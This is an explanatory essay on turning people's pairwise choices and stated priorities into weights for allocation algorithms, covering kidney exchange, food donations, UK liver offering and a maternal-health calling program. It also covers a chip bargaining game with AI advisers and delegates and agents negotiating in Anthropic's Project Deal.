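Researchers ask people many times which of two patients they would treat first, then look for weights that would have produced those choices. They use this method because most people can make such choices, but few can say how many points a patient should lose for each year of age.

Suppose a hospital has one treatment to give to one of two patients, and considers only their ages and expected benefit, measured in extra years of life. Each expected year counts as one point, and the younger patient gets w points for every ten years of age difference. The hospital's ethics committee makes four choices.

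| Younger patient | Older patient | The committee chooses | So w must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30, gains 10 years | Age 60, gains 12 years | The younger | More than 0.67 |
| Age 30, gains 10 years | Age 60, gains 19 years | The older | Less than 3 |
| Age 40, gains 8 years | Age 60, gains 11 years | The younger | More than 1.5 |
| Age 40, gains 8 years | Age 60, gains 13 years | The older | Less than 2.5 |

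In the third row, the younger patient gets 2w points for being 20 years younger, and the older patient gets 3 points for the extra years of benefit. Choosing the younger patient means 2w is more than 3. Any w between 1.5 and 2.5 fits all four choices, so the hospital takes the midpoint, 2.

A 35-year-old who would gain 9 years and a 65-year-old who would gain 14 then need the same treatment. With w at 2, the younger patient gets 6 points for age and the older gets 5 for extra benefit, so the algorithm chooses the younger. With w at 1.6, which fits the committee's choices equally well, the younger patient gets only 4.8 points for age, so the algorithm chooses the older. The committee's answers don't settle this case, and the hospital settled it by picking the midpoint for w. It could instead ask the committee about a few similar close cases.

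Real respondents disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so no single weight fits every answer. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by treating each choice as partly random. It gives every patient a score, p, and puts the probability that a respondent chooses patient i over patient j at

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

If 75 of 100 people choose Ana over Ben, Ana's score is three times Ben's. The ratio reflects how reliably people prefer Ana, but it is weak evidence of how much more they think her treatment matters. If all 100 thought her claim was very slightly stronger, they might all choose her, and the ratio would be enormous.

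### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Some people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but is not compatible. A kidney exchange arranges swaps between these pairs of patients and donors. Often several sets of swaps would produce the same number of transplants. For example, a pair with a blood type A patient and a type B donor could swap with either of two pairs that have a type B patient and a type A donor, and the exchange has to leave one of those two out.

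Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's choices to break these ties. They first asked 100 people recruited online which facts about patients should count. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients in all 28 pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The table shows four of the eight.

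| Patient | How often respondents chose this patient | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| Age 30, light drinker, otherwise healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| Age 30, light drinker, cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| Age 70, light drinker, otherwise healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| Age 70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose among solutions that reach that number. Freedman and colleagues limited the scores to breaking ties because they had not asked respondents whether saving one patient could justify leaving two others without a kidney.

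In simulations of five years of matching, the exchange found a match for about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores. Every kind of patient had roughly the same chance when it didn't use them. When it did, chances clearly rose only among 30-year-olds and clearly fell only among 70-year-olds, and the exchange matched the top-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the bottom-scoring ones.

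Almost all of this change affected pairs that are hard to match. These pairs have a patient with blood type O, who can take only a type O kidney, or a donor with type AB, whose kidney suits only a type AB patient. Other pairs usually found a match either way. Favouring younger people therefore mainly disadvantaged older people in hard-to-match pairs. Respondents could not have known this when they chose between two patients on a screen. An exchange that used this method could run such a simulation and show respondents the result before adopting their weights.

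The exact scores mattered little. When Freedman and colleagues replaced them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the matches barely changed. This is reassuring when the scores only break ties, but the result wouldn't hold for an algorithm that could trade one large benefit against several small ones. Freedman and colleagues offer the method as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and medical staff.

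### Stakeholders' models vote on food donations

Pooling everyone's choices into one set of scores hides whose priorities win when groups want different things. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) kept each person's priorities separate and combined them by vote. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose where each donation went, and each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

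Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the poorest neighbourhoods can receive less food. The researchers asked staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors how to balance volunteers' time against the needs of poorer neighbourhoods. Each participant chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A program used these choices to learn how much weight to give each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and those who completed the process picked whichever represented them better, the learned weights or their own rules.

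Ten of these 15 people picked the learned weights and five picked their own rules. One man preferred his rules even though they predicted only 76% of his later choices and the learned weights predicted 90%, so choosing the more accurate model would have gone against his preference. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients. The Borda rule, a voting method, then turns the rankings into points. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place none. Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The next table applies those shares to an invented donation, assuming everyone within a group agrees.

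| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Distant pantry in a poor area | Pantry halfway | Nearby pantry |
| Recipients | 24 | Pantry halfway | Distant pantry | Nearby pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Nearby pantry | Pantry halfway | Distant pantry |
| Donors | 11 | Nearby pantry | Pantry halfway | Distant pantry |

Under the Borda rule, the halfway pantry wins with 124 points, against 116 for the distant one and 60 for the nearby one. If only first choices counted, the distant pantry would win with 46 votes. The Borda rule tends to favour options that many people find acceptable, so choosing it is also a judgement about how to settle disagreements.

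The dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, with their points and each group's average ranking, and makes the final choice. She can use information the models lack, such as a call reporting that a pantry's fridge has broken.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations and found that it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency, which they measured by how far donations travelled. So the dispatchers could have sent more food to poorer areas without increasing the overall distance. Because the test used past donations, it doesn't show what dispatchers would do with the recommendations.

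The vote also depended on who took part. Eight of the original 23 participants dropped out, and nearly all participants were white. The people who eat the food had no direct vote, so the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for them. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests similar voting for AI systems assembled from many people's models, and mentions weighting decisions by contribution, which at a food charity could give the most influence to the people with the most free time.

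### Answers that change and reasons that weights miss

Most surveys of this kind ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions about which of two patients should get a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the layout. In the larger of their two experiments, they analysed answers from 52 people, who saw six pairs of patients repeatedly, mixed in with many other pairs.

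When one patient had a clearly stronger claim, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. In the three pairs that divided respondents, they gave a different answer from their usual one 12 to 14% of the time. In one of those pairs, one patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years, while the other would gain 20 and had waited seven. The two also differed in dependants, weight and future working hours. Only five of the 52 respondents gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

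People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. They changed their minds more when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. Someone close to indifferent may not object much to either outcome, but a slight lean on the day of the survey could decide which patient gets a kidney in every similar case. An organisation could repeat the questions and use a lottery where people's answers keep changing.

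Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person disagreed on 17% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 22% for models of two different people. Much of this apparent inconsistency within a person comes from the method of estimation, because one session supplies few answers to learn from. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, models fitted to different sessions still disagreed on 11% of pairs.

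Asking more often would not help if the form of the model is wrong. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public while they decided who should get a kidney. Half used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a model that gives each factor a fixed weight per unit. One participant considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, because she thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent.

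Suppose a model learns that such a person treats having one child as equal to five extra years of life. Because the weight is fixed, a second child adds another five. A patient who has two children and would gain 10 years scores 20, and a patient who has one child and would gain 13 years scores 18. The model picks the first patient, but the person would pick the second. A more flexible model could include the threshold, but it would need more answers, and other participants had different thresholds or none.

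As with a blocked card payment, the choice alone doesn't reveal the reason for it. Some participants counted a patient's past drinking because they thought it predicted whether the new kidney would last, while others held the patient responsible for the illness. If both groups choose the lighter drinker, their data is identical. An algorithm trained on that data would keep penalising drinkers even if doctors found that past drinking made no difference to the transplant.

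Four of the 20 changed their opinions while explaining them, which could mean that their views were improving. Similarly, a volunteer in the food-rescue project had favoured large organisations in some choices and small ones in others, but when she wrote out her rules, she decided that size shouldn't matter. A survey that recorded only quick choices would have preserved an inconsistency she wanted to remove.

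Thirteen of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought AI could be useful for allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One interviewee liked the idea that a computer could apply fair criteria so nobody had to feel guilty about the result. But someone still chooses those criteria, and the consequences of that choice may be harder to see than those of a single decision about two patients.

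### The UK's liver score and its five-year limit

The UK's system for offering donated livers shows that a reasonable priority can have effects that aren't clear from how it is stated. NHS Blood and Transplant began matching livers nationally in 2018, aiming to gain more years of life from them and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre then considered how badly its own patients needed one.

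According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, such a scheme could favour the patients most likely to die without a transplant, those likely to live longest after one, or those whose lives a transplant would extend the most. The UK chose the last, which it calls benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant's presentation introducing the change, *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, credits the organisation's statisticians and its Liver Advisory Group.

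The Transplant Benefit Score estimates how many days of life a patient would gain from a transplant. It combines the predictions of two statistical models, one for how long the patient would survive on the waiting list and one for how long they would survive after a transplant. According to the website agediscrimination.info, the score uses 21 facts about the patient, including age, and seven about the donor.

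The score counts survival only over the first five years, or about 1,826 days. An invented example shows why this matters.

| | Patient aged 35 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 30 years | 12 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 27.5 years | 11 years |
| Gain within five years | 2.5 years | 4 years |

The younger patient comes first by a wide margin if the algorithm counts a whole lifetime, but the older one comes first if it counts only the first five years.

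A transplant unit in Edinburgh assessed 1,808 patients between 2002 and 2023, and their records show a similar pattern. The figures below are medians from a model that applies the score to these patients.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
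| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

With the five-year limit, the two age groups have almost the same predicted survival after a transplant, so their scores differ almost entirely because of their predicted survival without one. The scheme's stated goal was benefit, but between these age groups it worked much more like a rule that favours whoever is in the most immediate danger.

The prediction is also open to question, because the two groups were equally ill by standard measures of liver disease, yet the model predicted that the older patients would die much sooner. Doctors can check the prediction against what happens to patients, although biases in the waiting-list data could distort the result. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become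 severely ill before they scored that high. The systems in the United States and in Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs, did not give priority by age.

People who care most about preventing deaths in the near term could still defend the UK's result. After the scheme began, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates became more equal across age groups. But the scheme also aimed to gain more years of life, and a score limited to five years is a poor measure of that for someone who might live another 40. A longer limit would match this aim better, but the organisation would have to weigh that benefit against less certain predictions that go far beyond the available data.

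The pattern, like the false zeros in Allegheny's scores, was hard to spot from a single case. In 2023, agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients had always waited longer and that the gap was widening. That July, *The Lancet* published *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, a letter about the score from clinicians in Leeds and London (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023).

NHS Blood and Transplant had already updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022. The British Liver Trust also describes a change that gave priority to liver patients with multiple organ failure, some of them young, who had previously had few options. Both changes kept benefit as the scheme's goal. In May 2024, the researchers who had analysed the Edinburgh records still said the algorithm gave priority to older patients.

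The organisation might have found the problem sooner if it had monitored results by age from the start. Pairwise choices can test weights as well as produce them, so it could also have shown the people who chose the goal a few pairs of patients, such as the two in the invented example, and asked whether they agreed with the ranking.

### Turning an official's words into a reward

Priorities can also change faster than an organisation can redesign its algorithm. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose letting an official state a new priority in ordinary language, which a language model then translates for the algorithm. They designed the system with ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers.

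ARMMAN's health workers also telephone women who might stop listening, but there are far more women than the workers can call, so a planning program selects which ones to call. The program counts a woman as engaged if she listens to a message for more than 30 seconds, and it estimates how a call would change her chance of being engaged later. Behari and colleagues cite earlier field deployments in which this kind of planning reduced the drop in engagement by about 30%.

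The program's goal is a reward function, a formula that gives points for each woman who is engaged. The standard formula gives one point for every woman. To favour the oldest age group, the researchers wrote a version that gives 2.1 points for an engaged woman in that group and 0.1 for anyone else. The Decision-Language Model is meant to write such formulas from an instruction, in these steps:

1. The official describes whom to favour, and the language model also receives a list of the facts on record about each woman.
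2. The language model writes two candidate reward functions as computer code.
3. For each candidate, the planning program learns whom to call, and a simulation estimates who would become engaged.
4. The language model reads a summary of the results by age, income, education and other characteristics, and picks the candidate that best fits the instruction.
5. The chosen candidate becomes an example for another round.

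Behari and colleagues tested 16 instructions with Google's Gemini Pro, an early Gemini model, in a simulation built from the records of 7,668 mothers. They scored each plan on a scale where 0 matched choosing women at random and 1 matched a plan based on the researchers' own reward function. The standard formula averaged 0.57, the language model's first attempts averaged 0.87, and its choices after feedback averaged 0.93. The model reached at least 0.9 on 11 of the 16 instructions.

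These scores measure how well the language model recovered what the researchers meant. They don't show whether the priority was good or whether the system would work with real health workers. Behari and colleagues didn't deploy it, and they tested only English instructions, although ARMMAN would need local languages as well.

An instruction can also be unclear about whom to favour. The researchers labelled one instruction "Technically Challenged" and meant it to favour women who used a phone belonging to a husband or another relative. The language model's first attempt also favoured women who couldn't read and women who took calls in the evening. After feedback, it favoured women who used a husband's phone and had joined through certain organisations. The simulation couldn't correct this, because it showed the effects of each formula but not what the official had meant. The official would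 need to read a plain description of the groups that the formula favours before anyone phones the women.

The official would also have to check how strongly the formula favours older women. In one early attempt to follow the instruction about older women, the language model gave 1 point for an engaged woman in the oldest group and 0.6 for others. The researchers' version gave the oldest group 21 times as many points as everyone else. Both formulas favour older women, so an official who asks only for that has not specified how large the difference should be.

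Behari and colleagues recommend that health experts monitor the simulated results for each group and step in when a plan looks wrong. The summary given to the language model shows each group's share of total engagement, which can hide losses to other groups. Suppose one plan engages 130 older women and 470 others, and another engages 140 older women and 400 others. The older women's share rises from 22% to 26%, so the second plan appears to follow the instruction better. An official who saw the counts would notice that it engages ten more older women but 70 fewer others, and she would have to decide whether she wants that.

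## A bargaining game with AI as adviser, coach or delegate

Unlike an official who can decide alone how much a calling program should favour older women, a negotiator needs the agreement of another side with its own payoffs. The 2019 model of prediction and judgement left out how other people react to a decision. Researchers have since studied these reactions with a chip-trading game that gives every player's payoffs in dollars, so they can calculate how much a group could have gained and how much of that it missed.

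### How the chip game works

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody. For each of the other colours, a computer privately gives each player a value between 10 cents and $1. The players know this range but not one another's values.

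Each player makes three offers, so a game has nine turns. In each offer, the player states how many chips of one colour she will give and how many of another colour she wants. The other two players decide at the same time whether to accept, and if both do, the computer picks one of them at random. Everyone can see who holds which chips and what happened to earlier offers. At the end, each player earns the increase in the value of her chips, or nothing if the value has fallen.

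Suppose a game uses only green and red chips. A green chip is worth 50 cents to each player, while a red chip is worth 80 cents to Maya, 60 cents to Priya and 20 cents to Tom. Maya offers ten green chips for ten red ones, which would gain her $3 because she would give up $5 and get $8. Priya declines because she would get $5 for chips that are worth $6 to her. Tom accepts because he gives up $2 and gets $5, so he also gains $3.

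Surplus is the parties' total gain compared with making no deal. Here it is $6. The table compares this trade with two others that Maya could have offered Tom.

| Maya gives | Maya gets | Maya's gain | Tom's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 green | 5 red | $1.50 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| 10 green | 10 red | $3.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| 6 green | 10 red | $5.00 | $1.00 | $6.00 |

Green chips are worth the same to everyone, so the number traded only determines how Maya and Tom split the surplus. The total surplus depends on how many red chips move to someone who values them more.

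To score a group, Qian and colleagues compare its total surplus with the highest total that would leave nobody worse off than at the start. In this example, the highest total is $7. To reach it, Maya would have to buy all of Tom's red chips for four green ones and five of Priya's red chips for six green ones. Tom and Priya would break even, and Maya would get the whole $7. So a group can score 100% with a very unequal result. In practice, groups rarely get close to the maximum, because nobody knows the others' values and players may gain by hiding their own.

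### People, language models and a purpose-built program

Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States to play in groups of three. Each group played two games, for a total of 144. The researchers then replayed those games, with the same chips and values, using groups in which all three players were the same kind of AI. The AI players were two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a program written for this game, which the researchers call a Bayesian agent.

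The Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might place on their chips, with a probability for each. Suppose it offers three green chips for six red ones. Anyone who values a red chip at less than 25 cents would gain by accepting, so if both other players decline, the agent rules out those values for both of them. It then chooses the offer with the highest expected gain for itself, taking into account the chance that someone will accept. Its task is almost entirely prediction, because the other players' values are facts it can estimate and the values of its own chips are given.

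The game had three versions, with two, three or four colours. The table shows the average share of the best attainable surplus that each kind of group achieved.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

Complexity here means the number of possible trades. At the start of a two-colour game, a player has on average about 37 possible offers that would benefit her and might also benefit someone else. With three colours she has about 121, and with four about 251. GPT-4o's share of the surplus clearly fell as the game became more complex. People's share also fell, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The Bayesian agents did about as well with four colours as with two.

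Participants didn't report noticeably more mental effort in the more complex versions of the game. Qian and colleagues suggest that participants relied on simple rules, such as swapping equal numbers of chips, which take no more effort when there are more colours. One participant wrote, "I aimed to be fair and reasonable with my trades."

The difference between people and GPT-4o was not statistically significant in any of the three versions, but they bargained differently. The next table shows their average offers in the three-colour version.

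| Players | Proposer's gain from an accepted offer | Chips given per chip requested, accepted offers | Chips given per chip requested, rejected offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Bayesian agents | $3.17 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o offered many chips in return for few, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. People's offers were closer to even, and they rejected each other's offers more often. The Bayesian agents asked for a lot and were often rejected, but they gained enough from each accepted trade to come out ahead.

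Agreeing too readily can use up chips that a player needs later. In one game, a player gave nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue chips for ten red ones. That trade would have been worth $2.00 to the same player, but they had only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o often missed better trades in this way.

The Bayesian agents' success may not carry over to bargaining with people. They played only against copies of themselves, which accept any offer that brings a gain, however small. A person might refuse a trade that gave them 10 cents and the other player $4. The language models are also old, and newer ones may bargain differently, though not necessarily better. The researchers tried two smaller, more recent models, and about 90% of their offers swapped one chip for one chip.

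### The same AI in three roles

A follow-up experiment used the game to test how people bargain with an AI's help. The 243 participants played in 81 groups of three. The AI was a Gemini model set up so that it bargained better than people do, but the experimenters did not tell the players this. Each group played three games in random order, and the AI had a different role in each.

| Role | How a player makes an offer with the AI |
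|---|---|
| Adviser | The AI recommends an offer and gives its reasons; the player sends it, changes it or ignores it |
| Coach | The player drafts an offer and the AI comments on it; the player then decides whether to revise it |
| Delegate | The AI makes the offer; the player can see its reasons but cannot stop it |

The AI could also help players respond to others' offers. On every turn, players could use it or act alone, and the others didn't know that anyone had AI help. The experimenters compared the results with those of the 216 people in the earlier study, who had played without AI. They also asked participants which role they would choose if they played again.

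| Role available | Share of best attainable surplus | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53.7% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% |

The most popular role brought almost no improvement, while groups with access to the delegate gained 8.4 percentage points. Taken alone, this gain was statistically significant. But the experimenters tested three roles, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large effect by chance, and after they corrected for this, the gain no longer met the usual 5% standard. In addition, the comparison group had played on an earlier occasion, so other differences between the two sets of participants may have affected the result.

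Many people who preferred the adviser said it improved their play or let them stay in control. Those who preferred the delegate more often said it saved effort. Wanting control was reasonable for players who didn't know how good the AI was. Players who had trusted AI more before the game used it more.

### What people did with the AI's offers

The experimenters attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. With the adviser and the coach, people could change or ignore what the AI suggested, while the delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged. In all three roles, offers made with the AI created more surplus than those that players made alone and were larger, at about 12 or 13 chips compared with 10.

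Players asked the adviser for help with 55% of their offers. They sent about 71% of its recommendations as written and changed the rest. Of these changes, 49% made the trade smaller and 37% made it larger. Suppose the adviser recommends that Maya offer ten green chips for ten red ones, and she cautiously cuts this to five for five. If Tom would have accepted either offer, her change costs each of them $1.50.

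People paid even less attention to the coach. Only about 31% changed their draft offer after reading its comments. When responding to someone else's offer, they kept their first answer 96% of the time.

The filter probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If players asked for the adviser's recommendations 55% of the time and sent 71% of them unchanged, about 39% of all offers in those games were exactly what the AI had written. The figure was modestly higher in the delegate games, at about 49%, because players often chose to bargain for themselves there too. When players did change the adviser's recommendations, they lowered the offers by only about half a chip on average.

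Players' own offers also created more surplus in the delegate games. Accepted ones created $3.11 on average, compared with $2.68 in the adviser games and $2.75 in the coach games. A filter on the AI's suggestions can't explain this, because the AI didn't write these offers. The experimenters suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved trading for the whole group. Another possibility is that weaker players handed their turns to the delegate, so stronger players made more of the manual offers.

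Time pressure may also have put the adviser and the coach at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds for each turn, and the AI took more than ten seconds on average to reply. Players with the adviser or the coach then had to read the reply and decide what to do, while the delegate acted for them.

### Access to the delegate and use of the delegate

The experiment measured the effect of having access to each AI role more reliably than the effect of using it. The experimenters decided which role was available in each game, but the players decided whether to use it. Players who chose the delegate may have differed from those who didn't, for example by finding the game harder.

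With access to the delegate, the average player's gain rose from 17.9% to 20.7% of the best attainable surplus for the group, an increase of 2.8 percentage points that was not statistically significant. To estimate the effect of using the delegate, the experimenters adjusted for players who had access but didn't use it, which raised the estimate to 4.3 points. For example, if two-thirds of players use a tool and the average gain across everyone is 2.8 points, the users must have gained about 4.2 points each.

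This calculation assumes that one player's use of the delegate doesn't affect anyone else, but in a bargaining game it does, because every trade has two sides. If Maya's delegate makes Tom a good offer, he gains without using the AI, and the calculation wrongly credits his gain to the users. The 4.3-point estimate therefore mixes the benefit of delegating with the benefit of playing against others who delegate.

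Players who never used the delegate to make an offer averaged 21.8% of the best attainable surplus, slightly more than the 20.1% averaged by those who did. The experimenters report that this was a 21.6% increase over players in games without AI. At first sight, this is evidence against the fear that an AI working for one person will exploit the others.

But the increase could be due to chance, especially after the correction for testing three roles. Players who bargained alone may also have already been better at the game. In the adviser games, players who bargained alone did slightly worse than players in games without AI, even though many of the adviser's offers succeeded. If good AI offers were enough to help everyone else in a game, these players should have gained too. The experimenters concluded that at least part of the apparent benefit came from who chose to play alone. To separate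 this from the effect of the AI's offers, they would have to decide at random which players must delegate.

Even with a real average gain, players could still be exploited in particular trades. For example, a delegate could offer one player a generous deal and another a deal worth only a few cents.

### When a changed offer is not a mistake

In the chip game, the experimenters know what every chip is worth to every player, so they can call an offer inefficient. But they know only the payoffs they assigned. A player might also be willing to earn less in order to treat strangers fairly. The same problem of omitted payoffs arose with bail judges.

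Generosity alone, however, would not reduce the group's surplus. If the adviser recommends that Maya offer six green chips for ten red ones and she offers ten instead, she gives $2 of her gain to Tom and the total stays at $6. A change lowers the total when it makes the trade smaller or prevents it. People's habit of swapping equal numbers of chips can do this. Maya and Priya would each gain 50 cents if Maya gave seven green chips for five red ones. In an equal swap, Priya would get a green chip worth 50 cents for each red chip she values at 60 cents, so she would refuse. The equal swap looks fair because players can count the chips but can't see each other's gains.

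Experimenters could test whether such offers reflect a value or a misunderstanding by showing players how much each side would gain. A player who then switched to seven for five had probably wanted equal gains and had used the number of chips to judge them. A player who kept offering equal numbers of chips might value that equality in itself, or might just be following a habit.

A smaller trade can also be sensible by the game's own standard, since it leaves chips for a better offer later. Outside the game, an even swap may build trust that leads to future deals. Players can't get this benefit in the chip game, because they are anonymous strangers who can't talk to one another and the game ends after nine turns.

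People may also need less help in more familiar negotiations. *PieArena* (2026) reports on 23 pairs of students who bargained over several issues in a realistic exercise at the end of a business-school negotiation course. On average, the pairs captured 87% of the attainable joint surplus. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one from the chip game, because the students were trained and the tasks were different. Still, the low scores in the chip game may reflect the unfamiliar task of trading coloured chips with strangers as much as people's ability to negotiate. A delegate would have less room to improve on people who already capture most of the surplus.

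Another reason for caution is that the AI's role was secret. Players who learn that an AI is making the offers may become suspicious or try to exploit it. Qian and colleagues warn that people facing a model that concedes as readily as GPT-4o did could reasonably demand more. A company would be unhappy with a delegate that gave away nearly two chips for every one it received, even if it reached deals easily.

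The experimenters also gave the delegate exact values for its player's chips and told it to secure as much surplus as possible. A manager negotiating with a supplier rarely has such a list. She may not have worked out whether a 3% lower price would make up for a two-week delivery delay, and she may be held responsible for the deal if the AI gets it wrong. In negotiations over real goods, someone has to supply these values before a delegate can act on them.

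### Letting the AI act unless someone objects

The experimenters suggest delegation with a veto window as a compromise between the adviser and the delegate. The AI would prepare an offer, show it to the player with its reasons and send it automatically unless the player stopped it within a set time. More of the AI's offers should go out unchanged than with an adviser, because the player has to act to stop an offer rather than to send it.

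The experiment did not test this idea, and it could fail in two ways. Players might feel they had to inspect every offer, which would use up the time delegation saves. They might also veto the bold offers they would have reduced in the adviser games.

The closest field evidence comes from a Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 553 workers into three groups. One group could not override the software's restocking decisions, another could override them freely, and the third could lower the planned stock of at most two products per machine. Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but cut sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without harming sales, because workers chose better products to override.

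A limited right to object can therefore use some of what people know while preventing many of their poorer changes. But the company limited the number of overrides, not the time available for them, and it could judge the results by sales and stock. Experienced workers benefited most from the limit, so it may work less well for people new to a task, like the players in the chip game.

A veto also helps only if people can spot a bad action in time. Grunde-McLaughlin et al. (2026) studied people who checked the recorded steps of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. People with a veto window could likewise feel more in control without stopping more bad offers.

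The timing of the check also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on multi-step tasks. Checking at chosen points, instead of only at the end, cut the time per task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early error in such tasks can spoil everything that follows, so catching it soon saves work. Checking every step would have taken too long, so Zhou and colleagues used a model of the expected time to decide where to put the checks.

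Their participants could correct an error and have the agent redo the work. A negotiator usually can't take back an offer that the other side has accepted, so the player has to veto an offer before the AI delegate sends it. To save time, the player could review only offers above a certain size and let the delegate send smaller ones immediately.

The right limit on vetoes depends on why people object. A worker who knows that roadworks will keep customers away from one vending machine needs to correct only a few decisions, so a limit of two may be enough. But suppose Maya dislikes asking for more chips than she gives, and six of her delegate's next ten offers do this. With only two vetoes, she would have to let four of them through. She would do better to tell the delegate at the start never to make such offers. It could then look for the best offers within that rule, and she could save her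 vetoes for cases where she knows something it doesn't.

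## AI agents that negotiate alone: an office market and supplier contracts

Unlike the delegate in the chip game, an agent selling someone's old bicycle has no list of exact values, so it has to learn what the owner would accept. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested whether agents could learn this from a short interview. The owners could not veto the deals that followed.

### A market among colleagues

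Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend. Anthropic's language model, Claude, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each volunteer's answers into instructions for their agent. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals in the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the volunteers later met to hand over the goods.

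Anthropic ran four markets at once with the same people and belongings, and only one led to real exchanges. In that market and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each volunteer's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The table shows the estimated effect of using Opus rather than Haiku.

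| Outcome | Difference with Opus | Chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Share of listed items sold | 6.6 points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 37.8% |

Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so a difference of two or three dollars was substantial. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates may slightly overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because the agents also chose whom to trade with, and Opus may have found keener buyers.

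### What satisfaction ratings missed

The volunteers rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06, both close to the fair midpoint of 4. But deals that are unfair to opposite parties can cancel out in an average. For example, a deal that scores 2 and another that scores 6 also average 4.

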